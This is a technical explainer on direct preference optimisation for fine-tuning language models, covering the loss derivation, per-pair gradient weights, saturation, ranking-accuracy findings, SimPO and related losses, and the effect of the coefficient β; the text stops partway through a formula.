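# Sample weighting in direct preference optimisation and its effect on what models learn

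## What is direct preference optimisation?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method of fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the standard way of fitting language models to human judgements.

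RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses that people preferred. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores. DPO keeps the first stage and the comparison data, but then minimises one loss function over a fixed dataset, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. For a single pair of responses, that loss is −log σ(βΔ).

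### Log-probabilities, pairs and gradient steps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 has probability 0.1 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.39 − 0.22 = −2.30 (all logarithms here are natural). Long responses have very low log-probabilities. For example, a response of 300 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a log-probability of −208.

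The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It is treated as a probability distribution over responses, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. Where no SFT model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the better responses alone.

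A *preference pair* consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. The label may come from a human annotator, but in most popular datasets a strong language model now provides it, according to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF. In the standard form the label is binary, so it records which response was preferred but not by how much.

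Training adjusts the network's parameters in gradient steps. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would change as each parameter increased. Each step moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets that distance. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and averaged the gradient over a batch of 64 pairs at each step. Practitioners took some months to find settings that worked, and according to Lambert, they were surprised by how low the learning rate had to be.

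### From a reward to a loss

The derivation begins with the objective that RLHF already had. Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model:

maximise E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses drawn from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly departures from the reference model are penalised. In RLHF, the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, maximising its scores can push the policy towards responses outside that range or make it produce only a few high-scoring answers.

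This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they merge into the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, of the average of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β

Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

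π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum over all responses y of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Substituting this into the expression above gives KL( π ‖ π_opt ) − log Z(x) for each prompt. Only the first term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the best policy for the reward r.

Knowing the formula does not make it usable, because Z(x) runs over every response the model could possibly write. The contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was to read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

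r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. What removes it is the model of human preference that RLHF uses to train reward models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a statistical method for paired comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers y_1 to y_2 is

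exp( r(x, y_1) ) / ( exp( r(x, y_1) ) + exp( r(x, y_2) ) ) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 0.5, an even chance. A reward gap of 2 gives σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction cancels it. What remains needs just four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The last step puts the trainable policy π where π_opt stood and fits it by maximum likelihood, that is, by looking for the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. Define the *margin* of a pair as

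Δ = log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) )

The probability of the observed label is then σ(βΔ), and the loss is its negative logarithm, −log σ(βΔ). DPO minimises the average loss over the dataset.

The margin Δ measures how much larger the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is under the policy than under the reference model. It does not include β, and u denotes the product βΔ. The *implicit reward* of a response is β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), so u is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Fitting the policy with this loss amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model whose scores are log-ratios, which is what the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to.

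Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping Z(x) discards no information about the reward that matters for this purpose. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences between responses and the same optimal policy. Each family of such rewards contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

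The derivation also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy can represent any distribution, whereas a real network shares its parameters across all prompts and is trained on a finite number of pairs. Under those two assumptions, the derivation identifies the policy that training aims at. It does not determine which pairs the network fits first or how the probabilities of responses outside the dataset change during training.

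### One pair in numbers

Suppose the prompt is a question about the capital of Australia. The chosen response is a sentence naming Canberra, and the rejected one names Sydney. The log-probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.1, the original paper's default (it used 0.5 for summarisation).

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
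| Chosen (Canberra) | −14 | −12 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected (Sydney) | −10 | −11 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin is Δ = 2 − (−1) = 3, so u = 0.3. The sigmoid gives σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training has therefore reduced the loss on this pair.

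If these were the only two answers, the policy would still get the question wrong more often than right. It gives the Sydney sentence about 2.7 times the probability of the Canberra sentence, because the reference model started with a gap of 4 in the wrong direction and the margin has made up only 3 of it. A falling DPO loss shows that the gap has moved in the right direction since training began, but whether the chosen response is now more probable also depends on the reference model's initial gap.

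The DPO loss averages over all pairs using the same formula, but a pair's influence on the updates depends on its margin. A gradient step responds to the slope of the loss, and the curve −log σ(βΔ) flattens as the margin Δ grows. With β at 0.1, raising a margin from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.049, while raising it from 30 to 31 lowers it by 0.0045. Pairs that start with equal influence therefore stop being equal as soon as their margins differ. The gradient scales each pair by the factor βσ(−βΔ), which Rafailov and colleagues call a "dynamic, per-example importance weight". Lambert writes that DPO treats every pair "with equal weight", which is correct about the labels, since they don't distinguish a narrow win from a crushing one. It is wrong about the updates, and the gradient printed in the same chapter includes the factor that differs from pair to pair.

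### DPO in training practice

The first experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO. Developers adopted DPO within months. Lambert lists Zephyr-β in October 2023, then Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron-4 340B. He also reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO in several later comparisons, but says DPO remains in use because it is simple and because the data matters more than the choice between the two methods.

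DPO's place in training has since changed with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Their developers rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs no preference data because a program checks whether each answer is correct. In *Olmo 3*, the report on the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) observe that most recent work on reasoning models had left out preference tuning. They included it between SFT and RLVR and tested what it added.

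Their pairs used a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as chosen and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as rejected. They started from a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, although the score for following precise instructions fell. The model therefore learned something from the contrast between the two responses that it did not learn from imitating the better one. In a companion comparison, SFT alone scored 70.1, SFT with RLVR 71.9, SFT with DPO 72.7, and all three stages together 74.1. Those are single runs, so the smaller gaps are unreliable, but the result is a reason to keep DPO even when reinforcement learning follows.

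Other developers place the stage differently. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models of 3 to 14 billion parameters that all finish with an online variant of DPO, in which the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model compares them. This stage comes straight after SFT for the instruction-following models. For the reasoning models, it follows a round of reinforcement learning and is meant to improve their conversational behaviour. Mistral also changed the loss, replacing the binary label with the reward model's estimated probability that each response is the better one, and rescaling the loss to make it less sensitive to β. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a preliminary instruction-following model whose training ends with ordinary DPO, after two phases of SFT. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2 went directly from SFT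 to reinforcement learning. Every prompt in their training data had an answer that a program could check, so they saw no need for a learned reward that might add noise.

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, still lists DPO, SFT and reinforcement learning as the three key methods in modern post-training recipes. DPO is also available as a commercial service. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used OpenAI's DPO interface to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini, with 438 pairs per pass over the data and the coefficient set to 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 2 in different runs. The paper defines β as the reciprocal of that coefficient, so a larger β means stronger pressure from the preferences, the reverse of the convention in the original DPO paper.

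## How much does each preference pair count in an update?

Differentiating the loss gives a direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, multiplied by the factor βσ(−βΔ), called the *pair weight*.

### Deriving the weight

For one pair, with u = βΔ, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ(u)

The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(u)σ(−u). The derivative of a logarithm divides this by σ(u), which leaves

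dℓ/du = −σ(−u)

Since u is β times the margin, the chain rule brings out a factor of β. Writing ∇ for the list of derivatives with respect to all the parameters,

∇ℓ = −βσ(−βΔ) · ∇Δ

The margin contains four log-probabilities. The two from the reference model do not depend on the parameters being trained, so their derivatives are zero, and

∇Δ = ∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x)

Call this difference g. A gradient step moves against the gradient of the loss, so the pair pushes the parameters by the learning rate times

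βσ(−βΔ) · g

The factor σ(−βΔ) is the *relative weight*, which lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 − σ(βΔ), the probability that the implicit reward model assigns to the opposite label. With β at 0.1, the Canberra pair's margin of 3 gives it a relative weight of σ(−0.3) = 0.426 and a pair weight of 0.0426.

The original paper's main text is a better reference for checking this than its appendix. In the appendix, Rafailov and colleagues swap the two responses inside the loss, and the last line of the derivation has σ(βΔ) instead of σ(−βΔ). Taken literally, that would give the largest weights to the pairs the model had already learned.

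The weight depends on the parameters through Δ, but it acts as a constant within a single step. A programmer could compute every margin, turn the weights into numbers, and differentiate −βσ(−βΔ) · (log π(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x)) with the first factor held fixed, and the result would be exactly the DPO gradient. Differentiating the weight as well would count its dependence on the parameters twice. Each step changes the margins, so the next step uses new weights.

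### The weight is only part of a pair's influence

How far a pair moves the parameters also depends on the length of g. Two pairs with the same weight can move them by very different amounts, so the pair with the largest weight does not necessarily contribute most to an update.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) illustrates this with a simplified policy. Each response has a fixed list of features, and its log-ratio to the reference model is a weighted sum of those features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The direction g is then the difference between the two responses' features, which stays fixed during training, so only the weight changes. Suppose one pair's feature difference has length 1, another's has length 3, and the two directions are perpendicular. At equal weights, the second pair's update is three times as long. Its margin grows nine times as fast, because tripling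 the length of g triples both the length of the step and the margin's change per unit of step.

The weight cannot rise enough to make up for a difference of that size. A pair's relative weight starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1, so it can at most double, however badly the model does on that pair. But it can fall arbitrarily close to zero. DPO's weighting therefore works mainly by reducing the weight of pairs whose margins have grown, an effect known as *saturation*.

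In a real language model, g also depends on the length and wording of the responses. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. The terms for opening words that both responses share cancel exactly, because the model predicts those words from the same context. If the Canberra and Sydney sentences differ only in the name of the city, the shared words before it add nothing to g. Long responses that differ from the start contribute many terms. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) argues that longer sequences therefore receive larger updates in DPO and can dominate training. This is only a tendency, because the gradients of different tokens can point in different directions and partly cancel.

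### Every pair starts with the same weight

Every margin is zero before training, so every relative weight is σ(0) = 0.5 and every pair weight is β/2. All pairs therefore count equally at the first step, regardless of how well the model already ranks them or whether they are labelled correctly.

Even with equal weights, the first step depends on how many pairs pull in each direction and how strongly, because it follows the average of g over the batch. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows how much this can matter with a small synthetic example. Three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ favours the first response over the second. The third response's probability always lies between the other two, so no value of θ can produce the true order, but a negative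 θ at least ranks the best response first.

With ten comparisons of each kind, DPO settled at θ = −0.43. The best response had a probability of 0.48, and the average reward rose from 1 under the uniform starting policy to 1.17. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five of each other kind, DPO settled at θ = 0.40. The best response became the least likely, at 0.21, and the average reward fell to 0.895.

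The first step explains the direction in which θ moves. Comparisons of the first response with the third pull θ upwards on balance, because the first response is better, while comparisons involving the second response pull it downwards. All the weights are equal at this step, so 50 comparisons outweigh ten. The weights change after that, but not by enough to reverse the outcome. A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, but a language model also shares its parameters across pairs, and the composition of the dataset determines which pull is strongest at the start.

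### Is the weight largest where the model is wrong?

The usual explanation is that the weight concentrates training on the model's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues label the weight "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says more loosely that it is largest when "the model currently prefers the wrong answer".

A preference pair's weight exceeds one half when its margin is negative, which means that training has moved the pair in the wrong direction since it began. The weight does not measure which response is now more probable under the policy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the preference decision inside the DPO loss compares policy-to-reference ratios "rather than raw policy probabilities". The decision therefore describes how the policy has reweighted the responses.

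This mismatch can be much larger than in the Canberra example. Let c be the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the rejected response, in nats (natural-log units). The policy's own gap in favour of the chosen response is then Δ − c. A pair is *misranked* if Δ − c is negative, meaning that the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Suppose c = 50 and training has raised the margin Δ to 30, with β = 0.1. Then βΔ = 3, and the relative weight has fallen from 0.5 to σ(−3) = 0.047. The loss has fallen by 93%, from 0.693 to 0.049. Yet the pair is still misranked by 20 nats, so the policy gives the rejected response almost 500 million times the probability of the chosen one.

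The reverse also happens. The table compares this pair with one on which the reference model already agreed with the label.

| State of the pair | Reference gap | Margin Δ | Policy gap | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference disagrees with label, before training | −50 | 0 | −50 | 0.500 |
| Reference disagrees with label, later in training | −50 | +30 | −20 | 0.047 |
| Reference agrees with label, before training | +50 | 0 | +50 | 0.500 |
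| Reference agrees with label, after some lost ground | +50 | −10 | +40 | 0.731 |

Gaps are in nats, and a positive gap favours the chosen response. The policy ranks the pair with the largest weight in the table correctly, by 40 nats, and ranks the pair with the smallest weight wrongly.

Length alone can produce a gap as large as 50 nats. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a chosen response that is 72 tokens longer than the rejected one has a log-probability about 50 nats lower. This is a reason for caution about the word "misranked", because part of the gap in such a pair reflects length and is weak evidence of which answer the model would tend to give.

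*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reaches the same result by treating DPO as a smooth version of a margin ranking loss, which penalises a pair until its gap passes a target. In DPO, the target is the reference model's gap for that pair. When the reference model prefers the rejected response, the target is negative, so a policy can reach a low loss while still preferring that response. The paper describes this as a failure and proposes losses whose targets cannot fall below zero.

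Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of training. A policy that learns a weak preference but keeps a strong prior ranking may still satisfy the objective that DPO inherits from RLHF. The problem is more serious for developers who expect DPO to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

### How often does DPO correct a ranking?

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs for which a language model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They tested open models on 1,000 examples sampled from each of six preference datasets.

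Fourteen models, ranging from GPT-2 to Zephyr-7B-DPO, had raw ranking accuracies between 45.5% and 46.7% on the test split of Anthropic's helpfulness data, so preference tuning made almost no visible difference. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability and helps explain why the accuracies were below 50%. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the accuracies to between 49.5% and 52.9%. On one synthetic dataset, however, most models had length-normalised accuracies above 90%.

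Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that perfect optimisation would give. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, the ideal policy has a margin of

Δ = (1/β) · log( α / (1 − α) )

With β at 0.1 and three out of four raters preferring one response, perfect training would raise that response's log-probability relative to the other's by 11 nats. If the preferred response started 50 nats behind, it would still be 39 nats behind after training. More than 99.3% of raters would have to agree for training to reverse a 50-nat gap.

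The calculation needs several ratings per pair, so Chen and colleagues used a validation set from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and responses with multiple human annotations. They repeated the calculation over a range of β values.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal (median over β) | Length-normalised accuracy | Length-normalised ideal (median over β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
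| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The shortfall is between 19 and 59 percentage points, and its size depends on how one treats unanimous votes. When every rater agrees, the formula requires an infinite margin, so Chen and colleagues replaced α = 1 with a value slightly below 1. A few raters can easily all agree on a pair that would split a larger group 80% to 20%. That would make the ideal accuracy too high, but it would not explain why models end up so close to their reference models.

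Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, on Anthropic's preference data. They sorted 1,000 of the training pairs by whether the model ranked them correctly before training and whether it did so later. The loss fell steadily. But in the Pythia run they detail, when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had misranked at the start. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

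Their main theorem gives the loss that a pair must reach before its ranking becomes correct:

ℓ ≤ −log σ(βc)

This restates the condition Δ ≥ c in terms of the loss. With β at 0.1, a pair that starts 5 nats behind is corrected when its loss falls to 0.474. The loss must fall to 0.313 for a 10-nat gap and to 0.0067 for a 50-nat gap. When a pair is corrected, its relative weight is σ(−βc), which is also 0.0067 for the 50-nat gap, so the last part of that correction happens with about 1/75 of the pair's original weight.

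Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild errors in the reference model can make a ranking "virtually impossible" to correct. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, since it contains no account of how training moves. A rough calculation separates the effect of the weight from the effect of distance. Suppose that g keeps the same length throughout and that other pairs do not interfere. The number of steps needed to reach a margin Δ is then proportional to

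Δ + ( e^(βΔ) − 1 ) / β

If the relative weight stayed at one half, the number of steps needed to close a gap of Δ nats would be proportional to 2Δ. With β at 0.1, saturation multiplies that number by 1.15 for a gap of 5 nats, 1.4 for 10 nats, 3.7 for 30 nats and 15 for 50 nats. Saturation is therefore a good explanation for why large gaps persist, but a poor one for gaps of a few nats, where the small learning rate, conflicts between pairs and stopping before overfitting probably matter more. The experiment did not vary the weight while holding these other factors fixed, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

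Higher ranking accuracy also does not always mean a better model. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 responses to training prompts at different points in a Pythia run. At first, ranking accuracy and the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred to a baseline rose together. Later, accuracy kept rising while that share fell. They found the same pattern when they scaled the reference model's term in the loss by factors from 0 to 2, with the two measures moving together when the reference model had more influence. They suggest that a policy far from its starting point can get better at ranking the given pairs while losing some of its ability to write. On this evidence, giving misranked pairs more weight would improve ranking accuracy but might still produce a worse model.

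These results come from models of up to 7 billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier. The training experiment used a single dataset, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. At about the same time, Meng and colleagues made a related measurement after DPO training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model responses with preferences assigned by GPT-4. In almost half of the training pairs where the chosen response had the higher implicit reward, it still had the lower average log-probability per token. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the agreement between reward order and likelihood order as "often violated in DPO", but as background to another argument rather than as a new measurement. The theoretical part of the finding holds for any model size, since it follows from the loss. How often today's models leave pairs misranked cannot be inferred from the 2024 figures,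 especially where developers draw both responses from the current policy and the starting gaps are likely to be smaller.

### A weight without a reference model

The method that Meng and colleagues propose, SimPO, removes the mismatch by changing the reward. Instead of a log-ratio to the reference model, it uses the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. It also subtracts a constant γ, so that the chosen response has to win by a set amount. Writing a_c and a_r for the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the relative weight becomes

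σ( γ − β(a_c − a_r) )

SimPO's weight does not depend on a reference model. It is high when the policy itself gives the rejected response the higher average log-probability, so the usual explanation of DPO's weight is accurate for SimPO, as long as the responses are compared per token. SimPO also divides each response's gradient by its length, which counteracts the tendency of long responses to dominate the update.

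At the first step, SimPO already gives pairs different weights, while DPO gives every pair 0.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, which are within the ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend, a pair whose responses have the same average log-probability per token has a relative weight of σ(1) = 0.731. The weight rises to σ(1.4) = 0.802 if the rejected response's average is 0.2 nats higher, and falls to σ(0.6) = 0.646 if the chosen response's average is higher by the same amount.

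SimPO's weight is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes this weighting as a form of sample filtering and compares two pairs of rewards, (−1, −3) and (−10, −30). The ratio between the rewards is the same in both pairs, but the gap is 2 in the first and 20 in the second. With γ set to zero, SimPO would give the first pair a relative weight of 0.12 and the second about two billionths. The paper proposes a loss based on the ratio, which treats the two pairs as equally well separated.

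SimPO produced better chat models than DPO in the experiments of Meng and colleagues. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline, the length-corrected win rate rose from 15.1% with DPO to 21.5% with SimPO for one Mistral 7B model, and from 40.3% to 44.7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The weight alone can't be credited for these gains, because SimPO also changes the direction of the update and drops the reference model. When Meng and colleagues removed the length normalisation from the Mistral run, the win rate fell to 11.9%, below DPO, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. That version's weight still followed the policy's own ranking of the answers, by total log-probability, so a weight that tracks this ranking was not enough to make training work well.

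Researchers also disagree about whether to rank responses by their total log-probability or by the average per token. A model can rank a pair correctly by one measure and incorrectly by the other. Meng and colleagues prefer the average because they consider it close to the quantity that guides generation. Chen and colleagues prefer the total because models sample from the ordinary probabilities, and there is no clear way to sample from length-normalised ones.

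### What happens without the weight?

Rafailov and colleagues support the weighting with an experiment. They write that a naive version of the method without the weighting can cause the language model to degenerate, and refer to samples from *unlikelihood training*. Unlikelihood training directly raises log π(y_c | x) and lowers log π(y_r | x), with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. When the coefficient is 1, each pair contributes g with a constant weight.

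*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* tests unlikelihood training on generating positive film reviews, with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. It leaves the method out of its comparisons on summarisation and dialogue because the outputs there were generally meaningless. The paper prints two of the method's summaries of Reddit posts, and both begin with a few recognisable words and then repeat "when" until they end.

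The collapse does not show that training needs extra emphasis on the pairs the model gets wrong, because removing the weight removes saturation as well as the higher weight on pairs with negative margins. Under DPO, making the rejected response less probable lowers the loss by less and less as the margin grows. The unweighted loss, −log π(y_c | x) + log π(y_r | x), has no lower limit. Making the rejected response one nat less probable always lowers it by 1, even if the model would already never write that response. Training can go on reducing the loss this way indefinitely, and because the parameters are shared, this also damages the model's handling of other text.

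The third change is that deleting the weight removes the reference model from training, and with it the only term that ties the policy to its starting point. This happens because the reference model appears in the DPO gradient only inside the weight, while the direction g contains only the policy. (DPO's relative weight also becomes constant as β approaches zero.) In their appendix, Rafailov and colleagues attribute the meaningless output to "unconstrained likelihood *minimization*", which fits this reading better than their explanation in the main text.

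Other losses keep saturation but change the weight given to pairs that the model orders wrongly. *Maximum preference optimisation* (MPO), from *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), multiplies g by the product of the model's preference probabilities for the two responses. This product is largest when the model is undecided and falls towards zero on both sides, so a pair that the model orders very wrongly gets little weight. At u = −3, the product σ(u)σ(−u) is 0.045, whereas DPO's relative weight is 0.953. *FocalPO* (2025) uses a similar bell-shaped weight, highest for margins near zero, to limit the influence of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's estimate.

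The MPO paper reports that DPO converged faster and attributes this to DPO's greater weight on wrongly ordered pairs. This suggests that the emphasis may speed up training, but that training can work without it, since MPO also converged. However, the two weights also differ for correctly ordered pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the emphasis on errors. A cleaner test would leave DPO's weight unchanged for positive margins and hold the relative weight at one half for negative ones. This would remove only the extra weight on pairs that have moved the wrong way, while keeping the reference model and the saturation.

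## What does the coefficient β change?

β appears twice in the pair weight βσ(−βΔ). The leading β multiplies every pair's update by the same number. The β inside the sigmoid sets how quickly a pair loses weight as its margin grows. Raising β therefore makes the early updates larger but also makes them shrink sooner, and these two effects push the final policy in opposite directions.

### Larger updates, earlier saturation

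The table gives the relative weight σ(−βΔ) and the full pair weight for four margins.

| Margin Δ | Relative weight, β = 0.01 | Relative weight, β = 0.1 | Relative weight, β = 0.5 | Pair weight, β = 0.01 | Pair weight, β = 0.1 | Pair weight, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.550 | 0.881 | 0.99995 | 0.0055 | 0.088 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| +20 | 0.450 | 0.119 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | 0.012 | 0.000023 |
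| +100 | 0.269 | 0.000045 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.0027 | 0.0000045 | 1 × 10⁻²² |

For any fixed positive margin Δ, the pair weight rises with β until βΔ = 1.278 and then falls. At a margin of zero, a larger β always gives a larger weight. At a margin of 100 nats the order reverses, and a pair counts about 600 times as much with β at 0.01 as with β at 0.1. At a margin of 20 nats, the middle value of β gives the largest weight of the three, and the maximum over all β is at 0.064.

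When β is very small, the relative weights are nearly uniform, because σ(−βΔ) ≈ 1/2 − βΔ/4 when βΔ is near zero. With β at 0.01, every pair with a margin between −20 and 20 has a relative weight between 0.45 and 0.55, and the update is close to a plain average of the directions g. When β is very large, the relative weight is close to 1 for negative margins and close to 0 for positive ones, so almost all the weight goes to pairs that training has moved in the wrong direction.

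The coefficient β changes the ratio between the weights of two pairs. A pair with a margin of −20 has e^(20β) times the weight of a pair with a margin of +20, which is 1.2 times with β at 0.01, 7.4 times with β at 0.1 and 22,000 times with β at 0.5.

### Does a smaller β let the policy move further?

The standard view is that a lower β should let the model move further from the reference model, because β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away in the RLHF objective. Lambert (2026) teaches this view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the book edition of the textbook cited earlier. He explains that β sets the KL divergence explicitly, because DPO steps towards the exact solution that β defines.

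The ideal margin from the previous section supports this, because it is proportional to 1/β. With three out of four raters in favour, the margin is 2.2 nats when β is 0.5, 11 nats when β is 0.1 and 110 nats when β is 0.01.

A larger β can be mistaken for stronger training that moves the model further, because β multiplies every update in the gradient. Some papers, such as *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, add to the confusion by defining β the other way round.

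The standard reading describes where training would end if it ran to completion, while the gradient describes how fast it gets there. A rough calculation shows how the two can disagree. Suppose that the data contain the same pair many times, with three labels in four favouring one response. The average update then moves the margin at a speed proportional to

β · ( 0.75 − σ(βΔ) )

This speed falls to zero at the ideal margin. Dividing β by ten makes the ideal margin ten times as large and the initial speed a tenth as high. Training then needs 100 times as many steps to cover the same fraction of the distance to the ideal margin.

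| β | Ideal margin | Margin after a short run | Margin after a run 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 2.5 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9.6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

For the short training run, the product of the learning rate, the squared length of g and the number of steps is 1,000. The calculation assumes that g keeps the same length and that no other pairs interfere. After the short run, the policy with β = 0.1 has moved furthest. After the long run, the policies are in the order that the standard reading predicts.

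Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. The ideal margin is then infinite for every positive β, so the distance a policy travels always depends on when its training stops. (The section on overfitting takes up what this means for β as a safeguard.)

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) points out that even the ideal margin depends on noise in the annotators' judgements as well as on the KL penalty. Let λ be the penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective, and let s be the amount of noise, so that annotators prefer one response to another with probability σ(reward gap / s). The usual derivation then gives the DPO loss with β = λ/s. A β of 0.1 could mean a penalty of 0.1 with one unit of noise or a penalty of 0.2 with two units, and the preference labels are not enough to determine which. Lowering β therefore has the same effect on the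 loss as assuming noisier annotators.

### A sweep over β

Kruzhilov tested how β affects training by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct with different values of β on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. All runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of 24.

Every pair weight starts at β/2, so the gradient at the start of training should be proportional to β. Measurements confirmed this, with the ratio of gradient to β staying constant to within about 2% across a 20-fold range of β. For example, the average size of a parameter's gradient was 4.12 × 10⁻⁶ with β at 0.0005 and 8.37 × 10⁻⁶ with β at 0.001.

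Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 let the policy move further from the reference model, as the standard reading predicts, but lowering it below 0.002 kept the policy closer. By the end of training, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 nats per token with β at 0.01, 0.83 at 0.002, 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.04 at 0.0005.

Kruzhilov explains this peak with a stopping rule. Suppose that training on a pair effectively ends when its pair weight falls to some small tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for everything that ends progress in practice, including noise in the gradients, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) = τ and solving for the margin gives

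Δ* = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

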